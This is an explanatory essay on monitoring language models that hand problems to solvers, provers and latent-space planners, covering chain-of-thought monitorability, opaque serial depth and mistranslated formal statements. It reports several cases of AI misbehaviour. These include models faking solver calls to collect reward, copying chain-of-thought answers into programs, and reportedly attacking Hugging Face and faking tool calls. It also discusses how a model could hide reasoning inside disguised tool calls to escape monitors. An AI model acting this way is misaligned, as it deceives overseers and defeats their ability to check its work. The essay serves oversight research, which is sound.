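# Overseeing Language Models That Delegate to Provers, Search Programs and Latent-Space Planners

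## How a language model hands work to a solver

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a hard question, it usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. It can also write requests to other software, called tool calls, which have a fixed structure, such as a short program or a set of named fields. The other software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. Many tool calls only fetch a file or a web page, but some hand over a whole problem to a solver, which is any program or network that receives a problem from a language model and works on it without using natural language. The handoff includes both sending the problem to the solver and returning the answer to the model.

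Language models can read a puzzle in English, but they lose accuracy as its constraints multiply. They can hand the work to a solver, which cannot read English but reliably searches large spaces of combinations. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained models to do this. A small model that had already learned general tool use solved 83.5% of their logic puzzles, and 97.2% after training that rewarded accurate use of solvers. Using a solver does not always improve accuracy, however. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) tested one model on 77 problems of scheduling, seating, packing and the like, and it answered 98.7% correctly when reasoning in plain text but 89.6% with a solver. According to Sarkar, the benefit of the solver is a guarantee that its answer is either a solution that meets the constraints or a proof that none exists. That guarantee covers only the problem the solver received.

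### Why developers read the model's text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. Developers can then block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. This is useful because misbehaving models often write down what they are about to do. One wrote "Let's hack", a phrase the paper cites, and another wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors with only the actions and final outputs. Language models now commonly serve as monitors, reviewing another model's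 tool calls, its chain of thought or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

Part of the case for monitoring a model's written reasoning rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer computes a single token, which is a word or a piece of one, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To bring an intermediate result back to an early layer, the model has to write it down and read it again, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the text. Korbak and colleagues, who make this argument, add that it does not ensure that people can understand the text or that the incriminating part of the reasoning appears there.

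The argument does not apply when a model delegates work to a solver. The model can write ten lines of input and read back one line that took the solver a million dependent steps to compute. None of those steps need to appear in the chain of thought, so someone reading it can't see them. Researchers measure this kind of gap by its opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation steps with no readable intermediate step.

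The text is also becoming weaker evidence of the model's own reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two imperfect proxies for monitorability at OpenAI: how well models reason without writing anything, and how far they can control what their chain of thought contains. Better base models reasoned better without writing, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over their chain of thought. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models scale. Taylor and colleagues, who test models before release, likewise found that many of the properties that support monitoring are declining, some faster than they had anticipated.

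How much a monitor can conclude also depends on which text it gets. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of access: the network's internal activations, the raw chain of thought, a processed summary of it, and the explanation on the user's screen. Outsiders often have only the last two. Programmers who use Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini get a summary of the chain of thought at best, as Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) note in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. The monitor discussed below has the raw chain of thought and the full log of tool calls.

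### One delegation in five steps

Suppose a manager asks a language model for a night rota that follows three rules: Ann or Ben must work, Ben works only if Ann does, and Ann works only if Ben does. The model calls a SAT solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. The model then tells the manager that no rota satisfies the rules.

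The model first formulates the problem. It picks variables, here one for "Ann works" and one for "Ben works", and writes the rules as a formal statement in the solver's language. A faithful statement has three short clauses: Ann or Ben; not Ben, or Ann; not Ann, or Ben. The model tends to discuss its variables and constraints before it settles on them, so a monitor can see much of this step. Amonkar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which a model was told to write a program and leave the solving to it. But in 85% of them, the model tried out values in its chain of thought anyway, often until it had a complete answer, and the program then usually computed the answer from scratch. This can mislead the monitor, which may read a fluent derivation that played no part in the result. Only 47 of the 1,791 programs that ran printed an answer from the chain of thought and computed nothing.

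The model then calls the solver. A common standard for connecting models with outside software is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 and which, according to *CP-Agent* (2025), moved to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. *MCP-Solver* (Szeider, 2025) uses it to connect chat models with several solvers. The model adds, replaces or deletes parts of the formal statement one at a time, the software validates each edit, and a final command starts the solver with a time limit. The monitor can see all these commands if they are logged, but it cannot assume that a call hands any work to the solver. When Sun and Meel stopped rewarding accurate formal statements in training, they found calls that loaded the solver Z3, printed a message that it had loaded, and did nothing else. These calls still earned the small reward for running without errors.

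The language model writes nothing while the solver runs. In Szeider's system, everything else waits until the solver finishes or the time limit expires; 30 seconds was enough for the test problems. The reply includes the solving time, but the monitor has no other information about the search.

The reply is short, and the monitor sees all of it. Szeider's software returns a status ("sat", "unsat", "timeout" or "error"), the values of the variables if there is a solution, and a yes-or-no field for whether the solver found a satisfying assignment. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no assignment meets all the conditions. The yes-or-no field is, by definition, also "no" after a timeout, so a model that relied on it alone could mistake a timeout for proof that the rota is impossible. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) guard against this sort of confusion in systems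 that join language models to rule engines by requiring the record to distinguish between a failed call, a reply in the wrong format and a logical "unknown".

Finally, the model reports the answer in ordinary language. Models can do this well. In *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), the assistant explained solver output clearly in all four planning cases, over five repetitions of each, though four cases is a small sample. A monitor can compare the report with the solver's reply, but the manager has only the report.

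The middle steps often repeat. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to query Z3 over several turns and to repair the formal statement after an error or an unexpected verdict. Their smallest model made 4.1 calls on average before training and 2.5 after it. Sun and Meel write the record of such a session as a sequence,

*r*₁, *c*₁, *f*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *c*ₙ, *f*ₙ, *a*,

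where each *r* is a stretch of reasoning, each *c* a call, each *f* the feedback from it, and *a* the final answer. All of these are text, and a monitor can read them. The computation that leads from a *c* to its *f* is absent.

### The kinds of solver

Solvers work in different ways. A SAT solver such as CaDiCaL gives one variable a trial value and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it, then goes back to an earlier choice. It continues until it finds an assignment that satisfies every clause or determines that none exists.

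SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend the same logic to numbers, arrays and other data. Z3 is the usual choice. When Sun and Meel let their model pick freely among five solver packages, over 99% of its calls went to Z3. In one of their examples, the task is to count the ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and boxes of six. The formal statement is 4*x* + 6*y* = 50, where *x* and *y* are non-negative whole numbers, and it has four solutions. Ganguly and colleagues describe how the same solvers can prove a claim. The model first checks that the premises are consistent, then adds the negation of the claim to them. If the solver returns "unsat", the claim must be true whenever the premises are. The consistency check matters because contradictory premises would yield "unsat" for any claim.

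A planning program takes a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the changes it makes, and returns a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The input is usually written in PDDL, and Fast Downward is a widely used planner. Proof assistants are used to prove theorems, and Lean is the best known one among mathematicians who work with language models. A person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, often with help from the assistant's search routines, and a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks whether the proof is valid.

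The other two kinds contain trained networks. In learned search, a network guides the search or the search takes place inside one. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, explores a tree of possible moves, using a network to estimate which moves are worth exploring and which side has the better position. A latent-space planner predicts and compares futures as latent states, which are vectors of numbers inside a network. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, can plan a robot arm's movements by converting the camera image and a picture of the goal into vectors. It then predicts the vector that each candidate series of movements would lead to and favours the series whose predicted vector is closest to the goal's vector.

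Early designs fixed the division of labour in advance. In program-aided reasoning, the model wrote Python and an interpreter did the arithmetic. LLM+P (2023) translated planning problems into PDDL for a conventional planner. Logic-LM (2023) translated problems into one of several logical languages and returned the solver's error messages to the model for another try. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, gave more of the work to a symbolic program, which derived all it could from a geometry problem. When the program got stuck, a language model proposed a new point or line.

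### Three ways the work escapes a reader

The reason a reader misses a solver's work varies by solver, and so does the remedy.

With only two variables, a SAT solver settles the rota in a few symbolic steps. They would fit on an index card, and the manager could follow them with a little patience. The reader doesn't have them because nobody set the solver to record them, so recording them would solve the problem completely.

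A rota for forty nurses over seven nights has 280 yes-or-no variables and about 2 × 10⁸⁴ possible assignments. A solver skips nearly all of these, but on a hard instance it may still take millions of steps. Each step is still legible, but no person will read them all. In an extreme case from 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to produce a proof of about 200 terabytes on a question about colouring whole numbers. A full log of that size is of little use to a human reader, but another program can go through it. Some solvers therefore return a certificate, which is data that lets a separate program confirm the answer without repeating the search.

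V-JEPA 2 is hard to oversee for a different reason. Its plans can be short, and an engineer could store every latent state it computes on the way, but those states are vectors whose entries have no fixed meaning that a person can look up. Even with a complete log and unlimited time to read it, someone would first have to find out what the numbers represent. Language models might develop the same problem. Korbak and colleagues warn that models built to reason in a continuous latent space might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

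One solver can combine these difficulties. Leela's search tree contains far too many symbolic moves to read, and the judgement that guides the search is encoded in vectors.

### Whether to believe the report

Two people allow four possible rotas, and the manager can check them all. If nobody works, the first rule fails. If only Ann works, the third rule fails, and if only Ben works, the second fails. If both work, all three rules hold, so a valid rota exists and the model's report is false.

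With forty nurses, the manager could not have tried every roster, and the report would have read the same. A solver can report "no solution" either because the request is impossible or because the model translated it wrongly. Sarkar describes a wrong translation in a case of intermediate size, a roster for six workers over five days. The model's first formal statement had no solution because it made the staffing requirement for the last day stricter than the request did. Once the model relaxed that constraint, the solver returned a valid roster.

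A proposed solution is easier to check than an "unsat" verdict, which means that no solution exists. If the model had proposed a rota, the manager could have checked it against each rule, and Szeider's system includes a second language model that does this. For an "unsat" verdict, the second model instead checks that every constraint in the formal statement also appears in the original request. If so, Szeider counts the verdict as valid "assuming solver accuracy".

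That assumption is only one of several the manager has to make. The model may have sent the solver a different problem. It may never have run the solver, or may have treated a timeout as a proof. The solver may have a bug. Or the solver may have found the rota with both at work, and the model may have misreported the result. What would the manager have to check, and with what tools, before believing that no rota exists?

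## Measuring the computation that leaves no readable text

Before asking how to check a solver's answer, it helps to know how much of its work the reader couldn't see. One way to measure this is to count the computation steps that had to happen in sequence with nothing readable in between. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses such a count to make the argument about transformers precise.

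A transformer can return a result to its early layers only by writing it down, so a model with 26 layers can do a lot of work in parallel but only 26 layers' worth in sequence before it has to write something. This limit matters only if some problems need long sequences of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of successive choices under uncertainty. Under widely believed conjectures, no computation with few sequential steps solves that problem in general, however much of it runs in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes the same for sequential decision problems more broadly. It cautions that the claim concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may handle most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A transformer may therefore be able to do more planning without writing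 than the theory suggests.

### Counting steps in a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a network's steps by describing it as a circuit of connected gates, each of which performs one simple operation on numbers. Some gates combine two numbers by an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The others apply a function with one or more smooth pieces to a single number, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. It is also roughly the time the calculation would take with one processor for every gate.

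Many circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network *f* is the depth of the shallowest one:

depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* that compute *f* of (the length of the longest path in *C*).

The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the network's parameter count. This rules out giant lookup tables that list the right output for every possible input.

An analyst then marks some points in the circuit as interpretable, meaning that a person could read what passes through them. The opaque serial depth is the depth of the longest stretch between such points. In an ordinary language model, the interpretable points are the tokens, so the longest stretch is the computation of one token at the model's maximum text length.

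The paper's example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. A gate takes at most two numbers, so adding four numbers requires two rounds.

| Layer | Multiply | Add four numbers | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | none | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | none | 3 |

The total is 9. Wider layers would add little to this, because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. Summing 1,024 numbers, for example, takes ten rounds.

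The same method works for real models such as Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. In 22 of them, each token can draw on only the last 512 tokens, and each layer has depth 169. The other four draw on the whole text and have depth 181 each at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Converting the input into vectors and the final vector into a token adds 48 steps. The total is 3,718 + 724 + 48 = 4,490. Halving the length of the text would reduce this total by only 8. Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the family, has a total depth of 11,662.

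These figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so the researchers construct one circuit and measure its depth. They also published a program that counts the depth in seconds, while a careful check by hand can take hours. The program's figures are about 28% higher than the hand counts because it misses some shortcuts.

### Designs with longer unread paths

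Other designs let information travel further without becoming text. Let *L* be the number of layers, *D* the length of the vectors and *T* the number of tokens. For a transformer, the bound grows in proportion to *L*(log *T* + log *D*), so longer texts barely raise it. A recurrent network passes a vector from each token to the next, so information can cross the whole text without being written out, and the bound grows as (*L* + *T*) log *D*.

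With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its last vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a word. If nobody can read those vectors, each step adds the depth of a full pass through the model to the bound. A model as deep as Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 such steps would have a bound of about 4.5 million. Opaque memory, which stores vectors from one conversation for use in the next, removes the bound because any stored item may depend on any number of earlier rounds.

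The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, other things being equal, developers prefer designs that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

These bounds depend on which points the analyst marks as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that no precise definition exists and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point. The other is to look at what training optimised that information for. If it was optimised mainly to imitate human writing, people can probably read it.

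The calculated depth can depend heavily on whether a model's intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, fills a block with random tokens and revises the whole block over as many as 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes along both the current tokens and a set of vectors. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 608,016 if those intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable. The same program gives a depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model.

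They then tested whether the vectors held information that words could not express. They reduced the information in each vector to the model's eight most likely tokens for that position, or to those with a probability of at least 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. Under the 3% rule, most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near that position. This is good evidence for the lower figure, though only for DiffusionGemma. The researchers warn that its design pushes the vectors towards ordinary words, and that other designs or heavier training might not.

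### A definition for use before training

Tests like these need a finished model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) wanted a rule that developers could apply before training, and they describe one in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They count a point as readable if it meets three conditions. The model must have learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material people can understand, including code and images as well as prose. It may output only tokens whose meaning comes from that early training. And the developer must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own internal vectors. As a safeguard, the researchers also require that training not send corrections backwards through the tokens as if they were adjustable numbers.

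Under the rule, the tokens in a chain of thought count as readable even if later training garbles them. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. They also classify DiffusionGemma as deep despite the tests by Engels and colleagues, and predict that reading a model's vectors will work less well as models grow.

Their gates are more permissive too. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

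depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the 1,954 they found by a detailed count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model was more than twice as high, so numbers from the two papers should not be compared directly.

By the Redwood measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deeper ones, owes much of its depth to a small calculation that it runs twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes about 100 steps, so together they add about 12,200 steps to a path. The calculation works on just 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned. Sheffield and colleagues call the high figure a flaw in their definition, since such a calculation could not hide any dangerous reasoning. The same objection applies to many solvers, which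 can also run very long chains of simple steps.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

The depth of a model's computation became a public issue in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra passes tokens through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, described the alarm that followed. Several researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

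OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so Astra's depth cannot be calculated from this comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that the depth of ordinary transformers doubles only every three or four years.

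*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects the main objections. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood paper, pointed out that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and could easily raise it. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, reported that the experts on circuits he had consulted thought a bound on depth helps only if it is very low. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives this some support by proving that transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length can track changing states and determine which points in a network are connected. Fabien Roger had earlier proposed a more permissive threshold, under which a model still relies mainly on text if no unread path exceeds 100,000 operations.

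On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed but say the cause is unclear. The decline occurred despite Astra's modest depth.

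### Whether a called solver counts

Sheffield and colleagues measure the depth of an "AI system", which can be one model, an agent with stored memories or a swarm of agents. They exclude computers the model reaches through tool calls and humans it talks to. They also advise companies to leave out models that are not general-purpose, such as image generators. Under these rules, consulting a chess engine doesn't increase a language model's measured depth.

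There is a strong practical case for excluding the steps a tool runs from a model's measured depth. A model with access to Python can start a loop of a billion dependent steps. If those steps counted, nearly every agent would have an enormous depth, and the measure would no longer distinguish a standard transformer from a model that reasons in vectors. The exclusion also fits the purpose of the measure. Sheffield and colleagues worry that a model could work out how to escape oversight without writing down its plan. A SAT solver works only on the formula it receives, so a model that used one to develop such a plan would have to write part of the plan into the formula, where a monitor could look for it.

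But for someone trying to follow how the system reached its answer, a step is missing whether it took place inside the language model or in a program the model called. When the output of one neural network feeds into another, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole as "a single large circuit". A game-playing network that receives a position from a language model and returns a move would seem to be part of the same circuit as the language model.

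If depth included the solver's computation, twenty calls would have the same depth as one, unless the solver carried unreadable data from one call to the next. Each request to the solver consists of readable tokens, so the language model's unread path ends there. A new path then runs through the solver and, if the solver's reply does not count as readable, continues through the language model until its next token.

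A compromise would be to include some solvers and leave out others. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would let a company ignore an image generator attached to a general-purpose model if the generator adds no general-purpose ability beyond making images. Applied to solvers, this test would let a company leave out a chess network, which is no help outside chess, but not Z3, which helps with timetables, logic puzzles and mathematical proofs. However, this would leave out the solver that is harder to oversee, since the chess network's judgements are encoded in vectors, while Z3's steps are symbols that a program can log.

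The boundary is hardest to defend when the language model builds the solver. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Murphy, 2025), a language model turned the rules of a game into a Python program that tracks play and lists the legal moves. The model also wrote functions to estimate how good a position is, and a conventional search program used the model's code to choose moves. A reader can at least inspect that code.

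A model can also write a program that trains a network, and coding agents can already do this for Connect Four in under three hours. People can read the training program but not the network it produces. Sheffield and colleagues count no added depth when a model writes training code, or even changes weights, as long as readable text comes in between. They also don't count the training process as part of the AI system. If the language model then consults the new network through tool calls, they exclude the network too, even though the language model decided what the network would learn.

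The exclusion also assumes that tool calls are what they appear to be. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative and faked some of their tool calls during the attack. In a comment under *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the post's author suggests that a model with enough control over its chain of thought could move its reasoning into a tool call and disguise the call.

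Leaving solvers out makes sense when comparing language models, but a company that deploys a model with a solver should also report a figure that includes the solver. Redwood Research's proposal already suggests something similar for AI models that communicate with one another.

### A search with 800 simulations

An invented example shows what this second figure might look like. A language model asks a program for a move in a board game, and the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves explored so far to a new position, has a network evaluate it and updates the scores that guide the next simulation. Suppose each evaluation has depth 500, including the bookkeeping, and the simulations run strictly one after another. The longest path is then at most

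800 × 500 = 400,000.

That is four times Roger's threshold, but it is an upper bound because some simulations may not depend on the ones just before them. If the program evaluated positions in batches of eight, the bound would fall to 50,000, although the network would do just as much work. Batching would not change a second measure that Sheffield and colleagues suggest, the total arithmetic that AI models do together without readable text in between.

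The bound would fall much further if the board positions counted as readable, because each unread path would then end at the next position. That would leave a depth of about 500, plus some arithmetic on the scores. It seems reasonable to count the positions, because the Redwood criteria are meant to ensure that symbols keep the meanings people give them, and the rules of the game already fix what a position means. A person can look at any of the 800 positions and see where the pieces stand. A strict reading of the criteria would still exclude them, because the search program did not learn to produce them by imitating human material. A planner that searches through latent states has no board positions, so its figure would stay at 400,000 unless someone could work out what the vectors mean.

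Even if the positions were readable, the overseer would know which moves the program considered but not why it chose one over the others. Engels and colleagues call the first kind of understanding variable transparency and the second algorithmic transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model whose intermediate text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the model changed its best guess, but finding out why takes more work.

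Neither 400,000 nor 500 measures how good the move is. The depth of a computation is also a poor guide to how hard its result is to check. A SAT solver can take millions of dependent steps to find a solution that a short program verifies immediately. A network of depth 500 may return a judgement that nobody can independently confirm.

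## Checking the problem the solver was given

When a language model tells a manager that no rota exists, the solver it used may have made no mistake. If *x* means "Ann works" and *y* means "Ben works", the manager's three rules are the clauses "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*" and "not *x* or *y*".

A rota with both nurses at work satisfies all three clauses. But if the model encodes "Ann or Ben must work" as "exactly one of them must work", it adds a fourth clause, "not *x* or not *y*". This clause excludes the only valid rota, so the solver correctly returns "unsat".

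Every later check then passes, because each one starts from the formal statement and the mistake was made before that statement existed. The log shows that the model did call the solver, a certificate would confirm the verdict because the four clauses do contradict one another, and the model's report matches the solver's reply.

An extra rule is harder to notice than a missing one. If the model had left out the third clause, the solver might have returned a rota with Ann alone, and the manager would have seen that it breaks a rule. When the solver returns "unsat", the manager has no rota to check.

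### How a formal statement departs from the request

Researchers have studied such errors most closely in mathematics, where language models translate problems into Lean so that a prover can work on them. A Lean statement lists the variables and assumptions in brackets, then gives the claim after a colon. Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes this claim, but it has no access to the English problem.

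| Error | Problem in English | Lean statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hypothesis | A continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a maximum | `(hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) : ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x` | False when K is empty |
| Dropped part | Show that a² + b² ≥ 2ab, and say when the two sides are equal | `(a b : ℝ) : a^2 + b^2 ≥ 2*a*b` | True, but only half the problem |
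| Wrong number type | n² ≥ 1 for every positive whole number n | `(n : ℕ) : n^2 ≥ 1` | False, because ℕ includes 0 |
| Contradictory assumptions | If x lies between 1 and 2, then x² < 4 | `(x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 1) (h₂ : x > 2) : x^2 < 4` | Provable, as any other claim would be, because no such x exists |
| Subtraction that stops at zero | a − b + b = a | `(a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a` | False: 2 − 3 gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3 |

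The maximum example is from *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026). The other rows are simple illustrations of faults that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports in published collections of problems. In one real case of contradictory assumptions, a problem about repeating patterns assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of the pattern. Under the definition the translator had chosen, Lean could trivially prove the opposite, so the theorem followed from a contradiction.

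False statements tend to be caught because provers fail on them. A true statement that differs from the intended one can do more damage. Mohammad and Sheikh show this by swapping two phrases in the maximum theorem, so that it reads "for every *y* in *K* there is an *x* in *K* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*)". Choosing *x* = *y* proves this version. A prover would report success without having shown that *f* has a maximum on *K*.

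Sometimes the English version of a problem is wrong before anyone translates it. For example, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that the published answer to a problem about whole-number solutions of an equation had two variables swapped, so even a faithful translation of the problem and its answer is a false theorem.

### How common the errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to score theorem-proving models. They examined 13 versions of these sets, counting copies and revised editions, with about 10,000 problems in total. They used small programs called checkers to search each statement for risky expressions. For example, if a statement contains *a* − *b* with natural numbers, a checker tries to prove that *b* is no larger than *a* and reports a finding if it fails. Other checkers look for values that disprove the theorem or for a contradiction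 among its assumptions.

The audit produced 4,833 findings, but most are warnings. Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 of them (Lean defines 2/0 as 0) and subtraction of natural numbers for 796. Only 398 findings came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault, and 199 of those were axioms in a single set, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a prover could cite it. The same problem may also appear in several versions. So neither total can be used as an error rate, but the machine-checked faults show that people had been scoring models on broken problems.

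These faults can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible. On the corrected versions, one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, another of the five sets, many faulty statements were too easy, and pass rates fell after people repaired them.

The best-known benchmark, miniF2F, contains 488 problems, many from mathematics competitions. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared its formal and English statements and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. Sixteen formal statements were unprovable, and many others were simpler than the original problems. The researchers then ran complete pipelines, in which one model translated a problem and another proved it. Lean accepted the best pair's proofs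 for 77.5% of the test problems, but the score fell to 49.2% when proofs of excessively simplified problems earned no credit. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the scores were 74.2% and 69.7%, which suggests that most of the gap had come from flaws in the original statements.

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh instead checked fresh translations and found that 19% of one leading translator's statements in graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original. Any of these mistranslated statements could have gone on to a prover. The result covers only one translator on one hard subject, and a model that schedules nurses may do much better or worse.

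### Translators that repair mistakes

Some errors arise because the translator improves the text it was given. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs in linear algebra. The student writes in ordinary English, a language model translates each step into Lean, and a prover tries to verify it. Experts compared the Lean with what the students wrote. The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and for 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%), which are the steps where students most needed it to be accurate.

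In 12 cases, the cause was a loop that sent compiler errors back to the model doing the translation. For example, if a student forgot to transpose a matrix and multiplied two matrices whose sizes did not match, Lean rejected the translated statement, and the model revised it until it compiled by putting the transpose back. The model had instructions to preserve mistakes, but the statement could not compile with this one in it. Many systems that write input for solvers use the same kind of loop.

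Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, found the same behavior when no compiler feedback prompted a repair. They changed one number or symbol in a written proof and asked seven models to translate the result. Five of the models restored the original in about 90% or more of the outputs the researchers could classify. Two systems built specifically for translating proofs did so in more than half. One edited proof contained the false step "Rewrite 4 as 5²", and the translation had 2² instead.

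The models followed edits to the problem more often than edits to the proof. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only general-purpose model in the test, restored the original problem in 73% to 86% of classifiable cases. The test problems came from well-known collections, so the model may have memorized them. If so, the risk of this error is highest when a request differs from a familiar problem in one important detail.

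### Answers written into the program

A formal statement can also be wrong because the model has already decided on an answer. Suppose the model concludes in its chain of thought that Ann is off tonight and adds the clause "not *x*" to the manager's three rules. The first rule now requires Ben to work and the second forbids it, so the solver will return "unsat", which only confirms a decision the model made without the solver.

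Amonkar and colleagues studied models that solve problems while supposedly just translating them. They found that 163 programs, 9% of those that ran, took something from the answer in the chain of thought. Of these, 47 printed the whole answer, 88 fixed some of the decisions in advance, and 28 searched in an order chosen to reach the model's answer first. Forty of the 47 came from one model writing Python for one task, planning a series of meetings, so outright copying may be rare elsewhere.

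Tests that check only a program's output cannot detect the copying when the answer is right. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer from the chain of thought passed. When the chain of thought's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it failed, as did 12 of the 13 with some decisions fixed. Of the 84 programs that searched independently after a wrong answer, 32% found a correct one, but 37 reached the same wrong answer as the chain of thought. Either those 37 contained copying that the researchers missed, or the model had misread the problem and carried the same misreading into both the chain of thought and the program.

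Warning the model not to solve the problem itself reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the details reduced it by 97% with no loss of accuracy, in tests of two models on two scheduling tasks. The researchers replaced names, times and places with labels such as Person1 and T1, and the program received the real values only when it ran. A model that cannot see the values cannot write the answer into the program, although it can still add a rule that Person1 and Person2 must not both work.

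### Translating the statement back

Mohammad and Sheikh compared several ways to catch bad translations, using a set of 2,183 problems. They had introduced most of the errors in the set by applying fixed rules. They set nearly all the methods to raise a false alarm on about 3% of sound statements.

| Method | Bad translations caught | Cost, relative to compiling |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the statement compiles | 11.4% | 1 |
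| Try to prove the statement | 41.2% | 18 |
| Translate it back into English and compare | 58.9% | 4 |
| Ask a language model whether it matches | 63.3% | 2 |
| Test what it implies and what implies it | 89.6% | 26 |

Mohammad and Sheikh developed the method in the last row, and nobody represented the other methods in the comparison, so the ranking is more informative than the exact figures.

Translating the formal statement back into English is the easiest method to explain to someone who does not read Lean. The model that writes the English should not see the original request, or it may copy from it, and LeanSide follows this rule. For the rota, the extra clause would be translated as "Ann and Ben must not both work", and the manager would probably object. The method is less reliable when a symbol has an unusual meaning. `a - b` will most likely be translated as "a minus b", and the reader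 will not learn that the subtraction stops at zero.

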